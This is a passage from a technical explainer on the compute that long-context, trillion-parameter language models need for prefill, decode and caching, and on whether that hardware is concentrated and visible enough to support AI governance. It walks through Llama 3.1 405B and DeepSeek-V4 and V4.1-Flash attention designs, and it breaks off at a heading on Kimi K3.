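# The compute that long-context, trillion-parameter AI models need, and how concentrated and visible it is

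## Context windows, model size and accelerators

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers the developer adjusts during training to reduce the program's errors in predicting trillions of tokens of existing text. The largest models with a published size have more than a trillion parameters, and most leading models accept about a million tokens in one request. According to Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens correspond to about 500 pages, so a million would fill about 2,500.

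Such models run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, like Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The best of these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, draw a lot of power and come from a handful of suppliers. Regulators may therefore be able to count them, unlike ideas or algorithms, which is why computing power, or "compute", matters in AI governance. How useful the count is depends on how many chips the models need, which differs greatly between answering one request, running a service for many users and training the model.

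### One request, from input to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent why one test in a large software project fails. A coding agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model specifies, such as opening a file or running a test. The agent sends the model the programmer's question, standing instructions and much of the project's source code, 600,000 tokens in all.

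The service that runs the model first cuts this text into tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a longer word or a single character. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token for Gemini models averages about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Three quarters of a word per token is a fair rule of thumb for English prose, though less so for code. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting both input and output. With a window of one million tokens, this request leaves at most 400,000 for the answer and any reasoning the model writes out first.

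Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Most layers do two kinds of work, one of which is attention, where a token draws information from earlier tokens. In standard attention, the layer computes three more lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of those tokens' values. This lets a variable name in one file pick up information from the line that defines it, hundreds of pages earlier.

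The other kind of work processes each token separately, and most of a large model's parameters are used here. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all of them. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the layer holds many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a small example from Google with 25.2 billion parameters, of which only about 3.8 billion are "active", or in use, for each token, because each layer selects eight experts from a pool of 128 and adds one that all tokens share. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the operator has to store them all.

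The first stage of the request is prefill, in which the model processes its input. All 600,000 input tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process many of them in parallel, storing their keys and values in the KV cache as it does. At the end of prefill, the model produces the first token of its answer.

The next phase is decode, in which the model writes one token at a time and must finish each before starting the next. Each new token needs a separate pass through the layers, where attention reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache instead of recomputing them.

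The cache grows in proportion to the context, and it can take up more memory than the model itself. *MosaicKV* (Qiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for compressing the cache, gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Eight simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens each need 128 gigabytes of cache, eight times as much as the model's parameters. At a million tokens each, they need a terabyte. Attention accounts for 84.7% of the wait between one output token and the next at 128,000 tokens of context, and 97.9% at a million. Llama 3.1 8B has a conventional design, and several newer models store much less per token.

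The programmer's request usually takes more than one model response. The model may first ask to run the failing test; the agent runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. If the service has kept the KV cache, it only has to prefill the new part. In its announcement of Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding workloads hit the cache, and charges $0.30 per million for these and $3.00 per million for the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a larger discount, with prices of $0.20 per million cached tokens and $8 per million uncached input tokens. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but a coding agent that resends 600,000 tokens fifty times clearly does not cause fifty full prefills.

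### What an accelerator offers

Three properties of an accelerator matter most for this work:

- Its arithmetic speed, in FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. (A plain number of FLOP is an amount of computation, such as the total for a training run. FLOP per second is a rate.)
- The capacity of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip.
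- The bandwidth of that memory, meaning how many bytes per second the chip can read from it or write to it.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the common yardstick, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and has 80 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Speed, memory capacity and bandwidth can each limit performance, and each in turn limits the request above if the model is Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

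The first constraint is memory capacity. Kimi stores its weights (another word for parameters) in a 4-bit number format, so they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 0.08 terabytes of memory, so the model does not fit on one, even before any keys and values are stored.

Now imagine an H100 with enough extra memory to hold everything, but no other change. In prefill, each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. For 600,000 tokens that makes

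600,000 × 104 billion × 2 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or a little over two minutes at peak speed, even with attention left out. Reading all the weights from memory once would take less than half a second. Here arithmetic speed is the limit.

Decode, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read the active weights, about 52 gigabytes, which takes 15.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic on them takes 0.2 milliseconds, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. A long KV cache has the same effect. Qiang and colleagues profiled Llama 3.1 8B on an A800, an older Nvidia chip, while it decoded a 256,000-token request. The model used 90.5% of the chip's memory bandwidth but only 10.35% of its CUDA cores, which are its general-purpose arithmetic units.

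Operators reduce this problem by decoding for many users at once, so that each read of the weights can serve several of them. But each user needs a separate KV cache, and with long contexts these caches may fill the memory before the arithmetic units are busy, which makes memory capacity the limit again.

Analysts often count different accelerators in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. The conversion normally considers only arithmetic speed, not memory capacity or bandwidth. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under US export limits, reaches about 148 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so nearly seven of them make one H100-equivalent. Yet each H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, both about a fifth more than an H100. A count in H100-equivalents therefore greatly understates how useful H20s are for decoding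 long contexts.

The speed of the links between chips also matters. A model that does not fit on one accelerator has to run on several, which exchange intermediate results many times for every token. With a mixture of experts, a token may have to travel to experts on a dozen or more chips and back, in one layer after another. A standard H100 server joins eight chips with links that carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction from each chip, while the network between servers commonly carries about 50. The eight chips form a scale-up domain, a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's later NVL72 racks enlarge the domain to 72 chips. Kimi recommends running K3 on "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators", saying that larger domains make inference (running a finished model) more efficient.

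### Windows and sizes in late 2026

A million tokens is now the usual context window for a leading model. Qiang and colleagues note that 64,000 to 128,000 was typical a few years ago. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which all became generally available in November. OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as meant for the hardest projects. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory entry, gives its window as 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. OpenAI's own page for the preceding model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same figures. Anthropic's most capable public model is Claude Fable 5.2. ClaudeFast's *Every Claude Model*, an independent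 guide, lists its window as a million tokens, the same as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists for the previous version.

The context length a developer offers is partly a commercial decision. The older Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens for programmers who call it directly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, but 500,000 for subscribers who chat with it. OpenAI charges more for long requests. TrustList reports that once the input to GPT-6.2 Astra passes 272,000 tokens, the input price doubles and the output price rises by half for the whole request.

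Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the total or active parameter counts of these models, so any figure in circulation is an outsider's estimate. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* does disclose the type of design used for an earlier model, a sparse mixture of experts. A model's size cannot be determined from its price per token, because the price also reflects the hardware, the number of users sharing that hardware and the profit margin.

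Any calculation therefore has to start from open models, whose developers release the weights for download. The main examples here are two Chinese models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) presents DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 and was the largest open model at the time.

| Model | Developer | Context window (tokens) | Total parameters | Active parameters |
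|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1 million | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1,050,000 | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,048,576 | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1 million | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 million | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Both open models are very sparse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for any one token, and Kimi K3, which activates 16 of the 896 experts in an MoE layer, uses just under 4%. A long window does not require a model of this size. DeepSeek-AI also released DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has the same million-token window with 284 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active.

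Results from the open models may not carry over to the closed ones. When Kimi released K3, it acknowledged that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, and the makers of those two models have since released stronger ones. These may be larger or smaller than K3, or built quite differently.

### The argument under test

People who work on AI governance often reason from the size of these models to the possibility of overseeing them. If advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware, the thought goes, then governments can find its developers by finding the hardware, and can attach duties to the few organisations that have enough of it. The reasoning draws on two properties of the world's accelerators. One is concentration, the degree to which a few organisations or places own, use or supply them. The other is observability, the degree to which outsiders can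 learn where they are, how many there are and what they are doing. Set out in full, the argument has five steps, each of which builds on the one before:

1. **Long contexts and very large models raise the computation and memory that each token needs.** A longer context gives attention more earlier tokens to go through and makes the KV cache bigger. A larger model has more parameters to store and, as a rule, more active ones.
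2. **Serving and training such models therefore takes tens of thousands of accelerators.** A popular service answers huge numbers of requests at the same time, and a training run has to get through tens of trillions of tokens (33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro) within a few months.
3. **Few organisations can afford that many.** At an assumed $30,000 apiece, 50,000 accelerators cost $1.5 billion, before the buildings, the network and the electricity.
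4. **Outsiders can see installations of that size.** With servers and cooling included, 50,000 H100s draw something like 70 megawatts. That calls for large buildings, cooling equipment and a substantial grid connection, which show up in satellite images, planning files and utility records.
5. **What outsiders see therefore shows who is developing advanced AI.** An observer who knows where the large installations are, and whose they are, would then also know which organisations are in a position to build the most capable models, and roughly how far along they are.

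## What a million-token context costs with standard attention

The first step of the argument is that each token takes more compute in a long context. This is easiest to check on a model with published dimensions and standard attention in every layer. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has both, and Meta has timed it on a million-token input. It is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters are active for every token. Its design is old by now. Many newer models compress the cache or skip part of the attention work, so Llama's requirements are those of a model without these savings.

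According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each. Each head compares queries with keys and averages values independently of the other heads, so different heads can pick up different relationships in the text. Each token has one query per head in every layer, and each query is a list of 128 numbers (the head dimension, which happens to equal the number of heads). Keys and values are the same length, but each token has only eight of each per layer.

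Meta trained the model for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The model's dimensions still determine how much compute it would need for a million tokens, but not how good its answers would be at that length.

### The size of the cache

For standard attention, the size of the KV cache is

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number.

With 16-bit numbers, Llama 3.1 405B stores 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token, or about half a megabyte for roughly four characters of text. The first 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values, and the last is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. A million tokens take 516 gigabytes, and *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) derives the same figure. One user's request would fill the memory of more than six H100s, not counting the model itself. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers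 would halve it.

The cache would be far larger without grouped-query attention. Llama 3.1 405B divides its 128 query heads into eight groups of 16, and each group shares one key head and one value head. In the original design, multi-head attention, every query head has its own key head and value head. With that design, a million tokens would need 8.3 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 100 H100s.

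GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, lacks this sharing. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) put its cache at 618 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, far more tokens than the model could accept. Llama 3.1 405B has more than twice as many parameters but needs a smaller cache for a million tokens. Ganjihal (2026) calculates in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* that the smaller Llama 3 70B, which has 64 query heads and eight key-value heads, needs 42 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens and would need 336 without sharing.

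Sharing key and value heads reduces quality only slightly, at least on short texts. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) averaged the key and value heads of T5-XXL, an older Google model, within each of eight groups, then extended the model's training by 5%. Its average score on seven summarisation, translation and question-answering datasets fell from 47.2 to 47.1, while the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. Using a single key-value head for all the queries saved only another 0.04 seconds and lowered the score to 46.6. The longest inputs had 2,048 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about quality at very long contexts. Patel and Singh describe the grouped method as the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

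### The computation in prefill

Llama 3.1 405B performs two operations per active parameter, so its weights require 2 × 405 billion = 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, however long the context.

Attention adds work for every earlier token. A head multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and sums the products. It then multiplies the earlier token's value by the resulting weight and adds it to a running total. Both steps take one multiplication and one addition per number. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the formula

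attention FLOP per token = 2 × (key dimension + value dimension) × context × heads × layers.

The heads in this formula are query heads. Each of the 128 still computes its own comparisons, even when 16 of them share a key, so grouped-query attention reduces memory use but not this arithmetic.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 2 × (128 + 128) × 128 × 126, or about 8.26 million FLOP for each earlier token. Dividing the compute for the weights by this number shows that the two are equal at a context of about 98,000 tokens. Beyond that, attention takes more compute than the weights, reaching ten times as much for the last token of a million-token input.

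In prefill, the model computes attention for every input token. The first token has none before it and the last has almost a million, so the average token attends to half the input. Total attention work is therefore the number of tokens, times half that number, times 8.26 million FLOP. Doubling the input doubles both the number of tokens and the average number each one attends to, so the attention work quadruples, while the work on the weights only doubles.

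| Input tokens | KV cache | FLOP for the weights | FLOP for attention | Total FLOP | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 GB | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4% |
| 128,000 | 66 GB | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 516 GB | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | 84% |
| 2,000,000 | 1,032 GB | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 91% |

When a model processes a whole input (prefill), attention takes more computation than the weights once the input exceeds about 196,000 tokens, twice the context length at which this happens for a single token. Below that length, prefill computation doesn't grow much faster than the input. From 128,000 tokens to a million, the input and the cache grow about eightfold, while the computation grows 29-fold.

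These totals assume that the model starts with an empty cache. When a coding agent adds 5,000 tokens of test output to a conversation with 600,000 tokens already in the cache, processing the addition takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, because each new token has to attend to everything before it. That is 1.5% of the compute used to process the first 600,000 tokens, though the addition is only 0.8% as long.

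### Why the table of scores no longer needs storing

The memory that attention needs also used to grow with the square of the context length. A straightforward program for attention computes the match score of every token with every other token, writes the table of scores to the accelerator's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights out and reads them again. For a million tokens, the table has 10¹² entries, or 2 terabytes at two bytes each, for a single head in a single layer.

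*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to store the full table of scores. Its program loads a small block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for that block, uses them at once and discards them. The weights have to add up to one over the whole context, but each block covers only part of it. So for each query the program keeps the largest score so far, the sum needed to normalise the weights, and the weighted average of the values so far. When the next block contains a higher score, the program rescales the earlier results to match. The final result is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding.

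Dao and colleagues tested the method on a medium-sized GPT-2. They ran attention's forward and backward passes, as in training, on an A100 chip with 1,024-token inputs. The method cut traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It did 13% more arithmetic because it discards attention scores and recomputes them in the backward pass.

With FlashAttention, the extra memory for attention grows in proportion to the input's length. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the length. So does the memory traffic, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out, though there is much less of it than with the full table of attention scores.

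Recent refinements bring smaller gains. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% in tests with up to 32,768 tokens on one B200, a current Nvidia chip. Large further savings would have to come from computing less attention, since programs for standard attention already use much of the hardware's speed.

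### A million tokens in 77 seconds

In 2024 a team at Meta ran the million-token prefill on 128 H100s. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*, report that it took 77 seconds. Dividing 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by 77 seconds and 128 chips gives about 500 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. These were power-limited H100s with a 16-bit peak of 800 trillion, so the chips ran at 63% of peak. That is a plausible rate for well-written software. When Yang and colleagues ran the attention program alone on one chip, with that chip's share of the input, it reached 540 trillion. The formulas therefore describe the real cost well. (The 63% may be slightly flattering, since part of the model used 8-bit numbers, which H100s can process faster.)

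The 128 chips were in 16 servers of eight. Within each server, the team split every weight matrix across the eight chips, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip held one key-value head and the 16 query heads that share it. Between servers, the team used context parallelism, which splits the input instead of the model. Every server held a full copy of the weights and handled 62,500 tokens, a sixteenth of the input.

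Giving each server one continuous, equal stretch of the input would leave some servers idle, because late tokens attend to more tokens than early ones do. With 16 servers, the software instead cuts the input into 32 pieces and gives the first server the first and last pieces, the second server the second and second-to-last, and so on. Each server then has about the same amount of attention work to do and cache to store.

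Most of the model's work treats each token separately, so the servers can do it without communicating. Attention is the exception, because computing it for a token on one server requires the keys and values of tokens on all the others. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) describes an efficient way to exchange them, intended mainly for training. The servers form a ring. Each one computes attention between its own queries and the block of keys and values it holds, while sending that block to the next server and receiving another from the previous one. After a full circle, each server has compared its queries with every key, and it can combine the partial results exactly, as in FlashAttention. On 32 A100s, the method raised the maximum sequence length for training a 7-billion-parameter model from 128,000 tokens to about four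 million.

The transfers add no time as long as computing on one block takes longer than sending the next. Longer inputs help, because the computation grows with the square of the block length, while the data to send grows only in proportion to it. By Yang and colleagues' rule, 16 of their servers need an input of only about 16,000 tokens to avoid any delay from the transfers, assuming chips and network both run at peak speed.

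Yang and colleagues built two variants of the ring for answering requests. In pass-KV, each server keeps its queries and passes keys and values on. This suits a new prompt, because each token's queries in this model contain eight times as many numbers as its keys and values combined. In pass-Q, the servers pass queries on instead, then return the partial results to the servers that sent them, which takes an extra exchange. This is better for a short follow-up to a long conversation, which has few new queries but a large cache. In tests with 128,000 tokens on four servers, pass-Q was faster when less than about 5% of the tokens were new. With 1% new, pass-Q took 0.90 seconds and pass-KV took 1.02. With all the tokens new, pass-Q took 12.4 seconds and pass-KV took 11.5.

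With context parallelism, a 128,000-token prefill took 42.0 seconds on one server, 21.0 on two, 11.0 on four, 5.9 on eight and 3.8 on sixteen. Sixteen servers were only 11 times as fast as one, rather than 16 times, because each piece had become rather short. The speedup was closer to 16 times for a million-token prefill. Yang and colleagues put the time on one server at about 1,200 seconds, nearly 16 times as long as on sixteen. Extending tensor parallelism across servers worked much less well, because it requires the chips to exchange far more data. Four servers took 19.8 seconds to prefill 128,000 tokens this way, compared with 11.0 using context parallelism.

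Context parallelism also worked on servers with ordinary data-center connections, where each chip received only about 3 gigabytes per second. Prefill time still fell in proportion to the number of servers, up to four, the most that the team tried on that network. A long prefill can therefore run in a conventional data center, without the expensive network of a training cluster. The drawback is that every server needs enough memory for its own copy of the weights, so sixteen servers hold sixteen copies.

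The job could have run on fewer than 128 chips. It took about 9,900 chip-seconds, or 2.7 chip-hours, which would cost about $8 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Four servers, with 32 chips in total, could do it in about five minutes. Adding chips shortens the wait but barely changes the total amount of work. Memory sets the minimum at a few servers, because the weights and a 16-bit cache together do not fit in one server's 768 gigabytes.

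Meta (2025) later reported processing a million tokens in under a minute on a single server of eight H100s. The model must have been smaller than Llama 3.1 405B or used a form of attention that needs less compute, because Llama 3.1 405B with standard attention would have required each chip to run at about ten times its 16-bit peak.

### Why memory bandwidth limits decode

In decode, the chips read the weights once for all the users in a batch, but they read each user's cache separately. The amount to read in each step is

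bytes read = weights + users × cache per user.

Llama 3.1 405B has 810 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits. For one user with a million tokens of context, each output token requires reading those weights and a 516-gigabyte cache, or 1,326 gigabytes in total. If 32 such users are served in one batch, each user's share of the weights falls to 25 gigabytes, but the cache stays at 516, for a total of 541 gigabytes per token. Adding more users can't bring that total below 516. With 8,000-token contexts, a batch of 32 requires reading only 29 gigabytes per output token, about an eighteenth as much as with million-token contexts.

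Singh calculates the context length beyond which the hardware reads more data from the caches than from the weights. For this model, it falls from 1.57 million tokens with one user in the batch to 49,000 with 32 users and about 6,100 with 256.

Decode involves too little arithmetic to keep the chip busy while it reads the keys and values. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Sixteen query heads use each key and value, so the chip has only 16 operations to perform per byte. Its arithmetic units can therefore be busy at most about 5% of the time, and adding users does not help, because data and arithmetic grow in proportion. Each byte of weights, by contrast, is used for one operation per user, so a batch of about 295 users would use the chip fully if contexts were short.

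One H100 takes 0.154 seconds to read 516 gigabytes and 0.008 seconds to do the attention arithmetic. An operator can in principle finish sooner by spreading the reading over many chips, but communication between them may use up the gain. Yang and colleagues found that with one user and 128,000 tokens of context, the wait between output tokens rose from 46 milliseconds on one server to 60 on two and 71 on four. Each server had less cache to read, but the exchanges between servers took longer than the reading they saved. The result might be better at a million tokens, where there would be more reading to divide. Yang and colleagues recommend this method, context parallelism, for prefill, preferably in a system that arranges prefill and decode separately.

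Epoch AI finds the same pattern for Kimi K2.6, a more recent open model with about a trillion parameters and a compressed cache. On Nvidia's 72-chip racks, with 8,000 tokens of input, arithmetic limits prefill and bandwidth limits decode at every batch size it considers. Decode need not be limited by bandwidth, since some techniques do more arithmetic for each byte read, but ordinary batching can't raise that ratio enough for standard attention over a long context.

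The number of accelerators a service needs therefore depends mainly on how many people use it at once. Epoch AI assumes that people expect at least 35 output tokens per second. At that speed, one user with a million tokens of context on Llama 3.1 405B needs 18 terabytes of cache reads per second, the full bandwidth of more than five H100s. Real systems don't reach full bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, the effective rate was 30% of the specification, partly because that figure also accounts for communication between chips. At 30%, the user would need 18 H100s. A thousand such users receiving answers at the same moment would occupy roughly 5,000 to 18,000 H100s just for reading their caches. With standard attention, a popular long-context service could need tens of thousands of accelerators, even though any one request needs only a few servers.

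## How newer attention designs reduce that cost

DeepSeek's newest open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stores 890 bytes of cache per token, about 580 times less than Llama 3.1 405B. Several savings multiply to give this result, since the size of a cache is itself a product:

cache bytes per token = layers that keep their own cache × entries per token × numbers per entry × bytes per number.

Llama 3.1 405B caches one entry of 2,048 16-bit numbers per token in each of its 126 layers. Newer designs store fewer entries per token, fewer numbers per entry and fewer bits per number, and they store entries in fewer layers. They also reduce how much of the cache the chip reads for each new token, which saves bandwidth and arithmetic but not storage.

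### What each technique changes

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, reduces the numbers stored per entry. Each layer stores one short list of numbers per token, called a latent, instead of separate keys and values for different heads. Each head could rebuild its own key and value by multiplying the latent by a fixed matrix. In decode, the program skips this step by applying the matrix to the query instead, so that each head can compare its query with the latent directly. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model with 128 heads, stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. It would need 32,768 if it stored a separate key and value, of 128 numbers each, for every head.

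This design requires more arithmetic, because each head works with lists of more than 500 numbers instead of 128. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile in decode because all 128 heads use the same entry, so the chip performs about 240 operations for each byte it reads, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Compression along the text reduces the number of entries. The layer merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, and the model learns how much weight to give each entry.

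Sharing between layers reduces the number of caches. One layer computes and stores entries, and the next few layers read them instead of storing their own. Each of these layers still has its own queries, so it can retrieve different information from the same entries.

The simplest way to save space is to store each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts storage to about a quarter, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values. Small groups of numbers therefore share a scale factor, which takes a little extra space.

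Sparse attention reduces how much stored context the model reads for each new token. A small component called an indexer gives every earlier entry a rough relevance score, and the full attention calculation uses only the highest-scoring entries. The others stay in memory because a later token may need them, and the indexer's own keys slightly increase total storage.

DeepSeek-V3.2 combines MLA with an indexer that selects 2,048 earlier tokens for the main attention calculation, which stops growing once the context exceeds that length. The indexer still scores every earlier token in each of the 61 layers. With 64 heads of 128 numbers each, it performs 2 × 64 × 128 × 61, or about a million, FLOP per earlier token. That is an eighth of what attention in Llama 3.1 405B requires, but at a million tokens of context it comes to 10¹² FLOP for each new token, 13 times the FLOP needed to multiply by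 the model's weights.

### DeepSeek-V4, step by step

DeepSeek-V4 makes the indexer's work smaller by compressing the text first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, about half of which use Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA). According to *DeepSeek-V4*, such a layer works as follows:

1. It computes two candidate entries of 512 numbers for every token, along with weights for each number. For every block of four tokens, it then forms one compressed entry, a weighted average of the first candidates from that block and the second candidates from the block before. Each compressed entry thus draws on eight tokens, and neighbouring entries overlap.
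2. It compresses a second, shorter set of keys in the same way, with 128 numbers each, for the indexer. For each new token, the indexer computes 64 short queries, multiplies them by every compressed key, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest with learned weights. This gives one score per compressed entry.
3. It selects the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. A million tokens produce 250,000 entries, so it selects about 0.4% of them.
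4. All 128 query heads attend to the selected entries. Each entry serves as both key and value, which halves the storage again.

The other layers use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), which merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens produce about 7,800 entries, few enough for every head to attend to all of them without an indexer. The first two layers both use HCA, and the two types alternate after that. The model can therefore use fairly detailed information from a few selected places in the text and very coarse information from all of it.

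Both types of layer also attend to the 128 most recent tokens, uncompressed. Without this sliding window, a token could not attend to the tokens just before it, because a compressed entry only becomes available when its block is complete.

The report's settings are enough to calculate the cache's size. Each entry stores 448 numbers at 8 bits each and another 64, which carry the token's position, at 16 bits each, for a total of 576 bytes. The indexer's key adds about 68 bytes in a 4-bit format. In a CSA layer, four tokens share one entry and one key, so each token takes about 161 bytes. An HCA layer needs only 4.5 bytes per token. All 61 layers together need about 5,000 bytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for a million tokens.

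DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its FLOP per token, even though it has more active parameters (49 billion against 37 billion). Both ratios are plausible. Counting operations from the two models' settings gives about 3.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for V4-Pro and 1.1 × 10¹² for V3.2, a ratio that is also 27%. Work on the weights takes a third of V4-Pro's total, scoring by the indexer about 40%, and attention to the HCA entries most of the rest. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOP and 7% of its cache.

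### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: one cache for many layers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which went into service in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters in its main network. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design that compresses the text less than V4 does but shares much more between layers.

V4.1-Flash's 40 layers form a causal encoder-decoder, with the lower 20 as the encoder and the upper 20 as the decoder. In an ordinary model, each layer computes the keys and values it caches from the output of the layer just below, so every input token has to pass through all the layers before the cache is complete. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's cache is computed directly from the output of the encoder's last layer, so nearly all input tokens can skip the decoder during prefill. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. This suits coding agents, which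 process far more input tokens than they generate.

The first two encoder layers have only a sliding window, and the remaining 18 form three groups of six. The first layer in each group stores one entry for every two tokens and runs an indexer to select 512 of those entries. The other five layers reuse both the entries and the selection. The 20 decoder layers share a single cache with one entry per token. Every fourth decoder layer makes a new selection from it, because different layers may need different parts of the text.

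These settings explain the figure of 890 bytes. An entry has 512 numbers of 4 bits each (256 bytes) plus 32 bytes of scale factors, and its indexer key takes up 68 bytes, for a total of 356 bytes. Each encoder group stores half an entry per token and the decoder stores one, so the model stores

(3 × ½ + 1) × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

DeepSeek says this is 437 times less than its first model, DeepSeek-V1, needed, and about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. The figure leaves out the sliding windows, which need only about 3 megabytes per request at any context length.

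During decoding, the chip reads only a small part of even this cache. At a million tokens of context, the indexers read about 170 megabytes of keys for each new token, and attention reads a few megabytes of selected entries. Llama 3.1 405B reads 516 gigabytes per token at the same context length, almost 3,000 times as much.

The decoder also limits repeated searching. Its first layer scores every entry and marks 2,048 promising blocks of eight entries each. Later decoder layers search only these 16,384 candidates, however long the text is.

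As a result, decode computation rises by only a quarter when the context grows 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million. DeepSeek weights operations by precision in this count, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. This lowers the measured increase because the indexer does its growing share of the work in 4 bits. If all operations count equally, the increase is more than half, which is still small next to the growth in context. That figure is more relevant for chips without 4-bit arithmetic, such as the H100. Prefilling a million tokens with an empty cache takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by a count from the published settings, a two-hundredth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs.

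DeepSeek also changed how it keeps caches between requests. It stores the main cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so that a conversation can resume without a new prefill. For V4, the stored sliding windows took up nearly half of that space. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps them in ordinary server memory for only a few minutes. If they are gone when a user returns, the model reprocesses the last 128 tokens to rebuild them approximately. An exact reconstruction would require many more tokens, since each layer's window depends on the window of the layer below. DeepSeek reports that the approximation has a negligible effect on answer quality.

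### Kimi K3: a memory of fixed size

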